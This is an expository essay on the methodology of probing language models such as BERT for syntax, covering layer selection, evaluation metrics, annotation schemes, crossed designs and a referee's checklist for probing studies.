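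It is safer to say that Hewitt and Manning's probes recovered trees about equally well from layers 15 and 16 of BERT-large than to say that the model represents syntax best in layer 15. Layer 15 leads by 0.8 points of UUAS, which is roughly 380 links in a test set of about 47,000. Layer 16 leads on the other three scores, and all the differences are tiny. The DSpr values have only two decimals, so the gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02. Hewitt and Manning report no repeated training runs or margins of error, so the reversal between the layers may be noise.

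### Which layer is best

Claims about layers are especially sensitive to the method. In most studies, UUAS peaks in the middle layers and falls in the later ones, which suggests that syntax fades towards the end of the network. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found no such fall in BERT, but it gave the probe a weighted average of all the layers up to the one being tested. If a late layer loses information about syntax, the average can still draw on earlier layers. Both results can be right, because the usual curve shows what each layer holds, while this one shows what the model has computed so far.

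The choice of links could matter too. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes on deeper layers are more likely to recover long links. A score for long links might therefore peak at a deeper layer than UUAS on the same model, without either score being wrong.

Reporting only the best layer makes the problem worse. With 24 layers and two metrics, a researcher has 48 numbers to choose from. Chen and Chin call this kind of reporting "opportunistic" because different effects can peak at different layers, as two closely related effects did in all 13 of their models. Chen and Chin instead report the share of layers at which an effect is statistically significant in the predicted direction.

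A study that needs a single layer should choose it on development data. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* picked each model's layer by its score on the Penn Treebank test set. This slightly inflates the Penn Treebank scores, but not the BLiMP scores, which weren't used to choose the layer.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports four numbers for each model: average accuracy over the layers, the highest accuracy, the layer where it occurs, and a "center of mass",

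$$c = \frac{\sum_l l\, a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

where $a_l$ is the accuracy at layer $l$. It also gives 95% intervals, calculated by resampling the test examples. This is much more informative than a peak alone, but the center of mass can mislead when accuracy is high everywhere. Take five layers, numbered 0 to 4, with accuracies of 70, 72, 74, 82 and 90%. The peak is at layer 4, but $c$ is only 2.1, hardly different from the 2.0 of a flat curve. If 70% is what a simple baseline scores, subtracting it first gives 3.3. The intervals also leave out one source of error, because resampling the test examples doesn't show how much the scores would change if someone trained the probes again.

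### Crossed designs

The surest way to separate a model's contribution from a method's is to test every combination of model, probe, annotation scheme and metric. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* did part of this by testing each model with each probe. The probes' scores correlated, so a claim that one model's trees are easier to recover than another's has some support beyond a single probe. But the study didn't include DSpr, so its results can't show whether the ranking of models depends on the metric.

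A fuller design with 13 models, two losses and two annotation schemes would require training 52 sets of probes. Scoring each set by both UUAS and DSpr requires no further training. Based on Chen and Chin's computing time, all of this might take only about eight hours if the parser's loss is no slower.

For any two models, this design gives eight comparisons. If all eight favour the same model, the conclusion doesn't depend on any of these choices. If they split by metric, that is a result about the metrics, and the researcher can make a claim about the models only for one metric at a time. When two models are close, at least one of the eight will usually favour whichever model she prefers. She should therefore name her main combination before she sees the test results, and report the other seven as well.

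### Does BERT prefer one annotation scheme?

Kulmizev and colleagues compared UD and SUD and concluded that both multilingual BERT and ELMo "exhibit a preference for UD over SUD". UD's average lead on BERT was at most about 4 points, but its lead exceeded 10 points in some layers for Italian and Japanese.

They checked several simpler explanations for the gap. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences, left the gap almost unchanged. UD links are slightly longer on average than SUD links, but the difference didn't predict the gap. SUD was not much harder for full parsers, and when the parsers also had to label the links, they scored very slightly higher on SUD than on UD (86.8 against 86.5).

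Tree height did predict the gap. The height of a tree is the length of the longest path from the root to any word, and SUD trees are usually taller because SUD puts prepositions and auxiliaries between the content words. In Japanese, where UD has a large lead, the average height is 4.4 with UD and 8.2 with SUD. In Korean, where neither scheme has a clear lead, the averages are 3.9 and 4.1. Across the 13 languages, the extra height of SUD trees correlated at 0.82 with UD's lead.

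"Preference" may therefore be the wrong word. Taller trees contain longer syntactic distances, and the structural probe is trained to match every distance, so it may do worse on taller trees regardless of what BERT encodes. These distances also depend on the annotation scheme. In *the dog has chased the cat from the room*, *cat* and *room* are two links apart in UD and three in SUD, although Hewitt and Manning had hoped that using distances would make such choices of annotation matter less.

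Some of the evidence does suggest that the difference comes from the vectors. To attach *from* correctly with SUD, the probe has to work out what the whole phrase modifies. With UD, attaching *from* is easy, but the probe has to solve the same problem for *room*. Kulmizev and colleagues found that probes did much better on prepositions with UD and hardly any worse on nouns. If UD only moved the difficulty from one word to another, accuracy on nouns should have fallen.

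Training the 2020 parser's matrix on BERT's unchanged vectors, once with each scheme, would be a better test than using full parsers. If the gap disappeared, the structural probe's loss would be the cause. The results so far show that the structural probe recovers UD trees from BERT more accurately than SUD trees, mostly in languages where SUD trees are much taller.

The problem also affects probing for semantic roles, which describe who does what to whom. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed BERT's layers for these roles. The results differed between formalisms, and even between subtly different implementations of the same formalism.

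The researcher who compares long and short links has to be particularly careful here. In the sentence about the dog, the UD link between *chased* and *room* spans five words, so she would count it as the sentence's one long link. SUD replaces it with a link of three words and another of two, which leaves the sentence with no long links.

### Contrasts within one probe

Another approach is to compare two predictions from the same trained probe. Chen and Chin did this to test for *phases*. In Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, the grammar builds a sentence in chunks called phases and closes off most of each chunk once it is complete. Chen and Chin suggest that a model might represent words as closer together when they are in the same completed phase.

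They made 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

- *What did she see him eat?*
- *What did she expect him to eat?*
- *What did she think he ate?*

In each question, the pronoun and the last verb are one link apart under the intended parse, so a perfect probe would predict the same distance for all three. However, at most layers in all 13 models, the probes predicted a shorter distance for *he ate* than for *him eat*, and a longer one for *him to eat*. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, while the predicted distances were usually about 2 to 3.

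The probe's overall quality matters less here than in a comparison of two probes. The same matrix $B$ measured all three questions, so any difference between them must come from the vectors. The result also can't depend on the choice between UUAS and DSpr, because this comparison doesn't require building a tree or averaging correlations.

It's harder to say which property of the vectors causes the difference. The extra *to* might push *him* and *eat* apart, but it can't explain why *he ate* is closer than *him eat*. To check whether the meaning of the higher verb explains the difference, Chen and Chin compared *expect he ate* with *expect him to eat*, and *him* and *eat* were again further apart in every model. The pronoun in *he ate* also has subject form and the verb has a tense, so the model might be tracking agreement between them.

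To rule that out, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. They replaced the vector for a verb like *expect* with the vector for one like *think*, and vice versa, without changing the words of the question. They predicted that swapping in *think* would bring the pronoun and the lower verb together and push *what* and the pronoun apart, and that swapping in *expect* would do the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. If the direction of each effect were random and the two swaps always had opposite effects, all four would have held in about three models. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for the models that failed.

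The annotation scheme may also be a weak point in this study. Some linguists analyse *him* as the object of *expect*. A treebank that follows this analysis puts *him* and *eat* two links apart, while *he* and *ate* remain one link apart. Chen and Chin reply that they only need the distance to be the same in all three questions, and they confirmed with an automatic parser that it is. But the probes learned from a treebank, not from that parser. If the treebank treats *him* as an object of *see* and *expect*, UD itself would predict a shorter distance for *he ate*, and the extra *to* could explain the longer distance for *him to eat*. Patching wouldn't rule this out, since swapping in *think* could also change which verb the pronoun belongs to. Chen and Chin write that the parser's scheme agrees with UD on the relevant links, which anyone could check by looking up similar sentences in the treebank.

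The vectors differ between the questions regardless of the outcome. It is still unclear whether the difference goes beyond UD, as Chen and Chin claim.

### What 147 probing studies report

The review by Graichen and colleagues gives some idea of how often researchers make these distinctions. Of the 337 articles they reviewed, 147 used probing, and 85% of those reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues warn that publication bias may have raised this figure.

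They also recorded where in the model probing worked best, which 56 studies reported. It was most often the middle layers. They add that the line between "middle" and "upper" is somewhat subjective and varies between studies.

These two findings resemble the two main conclusions from Hewitt and Manning's table. The conclusion that a probe can recover *some* syntax is robust to the choice of metric, because trained models usually beat baselines by a wide margin on any reasonable one. The best layer can easily change with the metric. But the review can't show how much either of its findings depends on the metric. The database, as the review describes it, records whether probing succeeded and where performance peaked, but not which metric was used, so a study with a high UUAS and a study with a high DSpr would both count as successes.

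Probing success is also a coarse measure. Graichen and colleagues found no substantial differences in it between grammatical phenomena, although models' behaviour varies a lot from one phenomenon to another.

Few studies vary the model enough to support general claims. Only 13% of all 337 articles compared models that read in both directions, like BERT, with models that read from left to right, like GPT-2. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and 69% of the articles tested only English. Graichen and colleagues ask future studies to report complete data, because results depend on details such as architecture, size and training data. For probing, it would help to also report the metric, the loss and the annotation scheme.

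### An evaluation card for a probing metric

Researchers who explain individual decisions of AI systems have a similar problem with metrics. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed eleven surveys of that field and found that researchers often introduce metrics without saying what property each one measures, omit the conditions under which a result is valid, and rarely discuss disagreements between metrics. Few new metrics come with tests of sensitivity or stability, and many come without code.

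One proposal is to include a short card with every new metric. One field, "gaming risk", describes how a method could score highly without having more of the target property. For example, one metric removes the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. An explanation could score well by marking parts whose removal makes the image look unnatural, even if the model never relied on them.

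Here is a version of the card for the comparison of long and short links, where $D$ is the share of short links recovered minus the share of long ones:

| Field | Entry for $D$ |
|---|---|
| Target property | Whether a model's vectors encode long links as reliably as short ones |
| Context | The model, layer, probe, loss, treebank and annotation scheme |
| Assumptions | Five words is a sensible cut-off, and each sentence length has enough long links |
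| Validation evidence | Results on random vectors, planted trees and corrupted answers |
| Gaming risk | A probe that finds hardly any links scores near 0, like a perfect probe |
| Known failure case | Some schemes split a long link into several short ones |
| Disagreement with UUAS | Use $D$ for claims about long versus short links, and UUAS for claims about links overall |

The gaming risk is that random vectors give a $D$ of about 0, which on its own would support the claim that the model encodes long links as well as short ones. The researcher therefore also has to report the share of short links and show that it is well above chance.

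Gipiškis and Kurasova call their card a minimal standard and leave the choice of metric and tests to the researcher. They don't report testing whether cards improve research, and authors could fill them in carelessly. But a referee can at least ask about a specific entry that is blank or vague.

### A referee's checklist

1. **Is the main claim about a model, a probe or a metric?** If the abstract names a model but the experiment varied only the method, ask the authors to change the claim.
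2. **What changed between the scores they compare?** If more than one thing changed, ask for the missing combinations.
3. **When did they choose the metric and the layer?** If they chose after seeing the test results, ask for every metric they tried and for all layers.
4. **Does an established metric give the same ranking?** If it doesn't, the authors should explain why.
5. **Is the difference larger than the noise?** Ask for several training runs and for intervals from resampled sentences, not resampled links.
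6. **What would a simple baseline score on the same data?** Two corpora can have very different floors.
7. **Would another annotation scheme change the result?** This matters most for claims about long links, tree depth and function words.
8. **How could the score rise without more of the structure?** The authors should have tested the most likely way.
9. **Does the paper say that the model "uses" the structure?** That requires an intervention, and a high UUAS doesn't predict grammatical behaviour.

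A study can fall short on some of these and still be worth publishing with a narrower claim. Often the authors only need to name the probe and the metric in the sentence that states the result:

| Result | Wording it supports | Stronger wording, and what it would need |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's first layer beats an untrained network on UUAS and DSpr | "Training makes syntax trees easier to recover from ELMo's vectors with a linear probe." | "ELMo relies on syntax trees." Needs an intervention. |
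| BERT-large's layer 15 has a UUAS of 82.5 and layer 16 has 81.7 | "The structural probe does about equally well on layers 15 and 16." | "BERT-large represents syntax best in layer 15." Needs repeated runs and agreement between metrics. |
| The parser has the higher UUAS and the structural probe the higher DSpr | "The parser recovers links better, and the structural probe orders distances better." | "BERT encodes links better than distances." Needs a common scale and probes that are equally good at both. |
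| Probes score 4 points higher with UD than with SUD | "The structural probe recovers UD trees from BERT more accurately than SUD trees." | "BERT prefers UD." Needs the same gap with a different loss on unchanged vectors. |
| Probe distances differ between *he ate* and *him to eat* | "The models' vectors distinguish these two kinds of clause." | "The models represent phases." Needs a check of the treebank's own distances and tests in other languages. |
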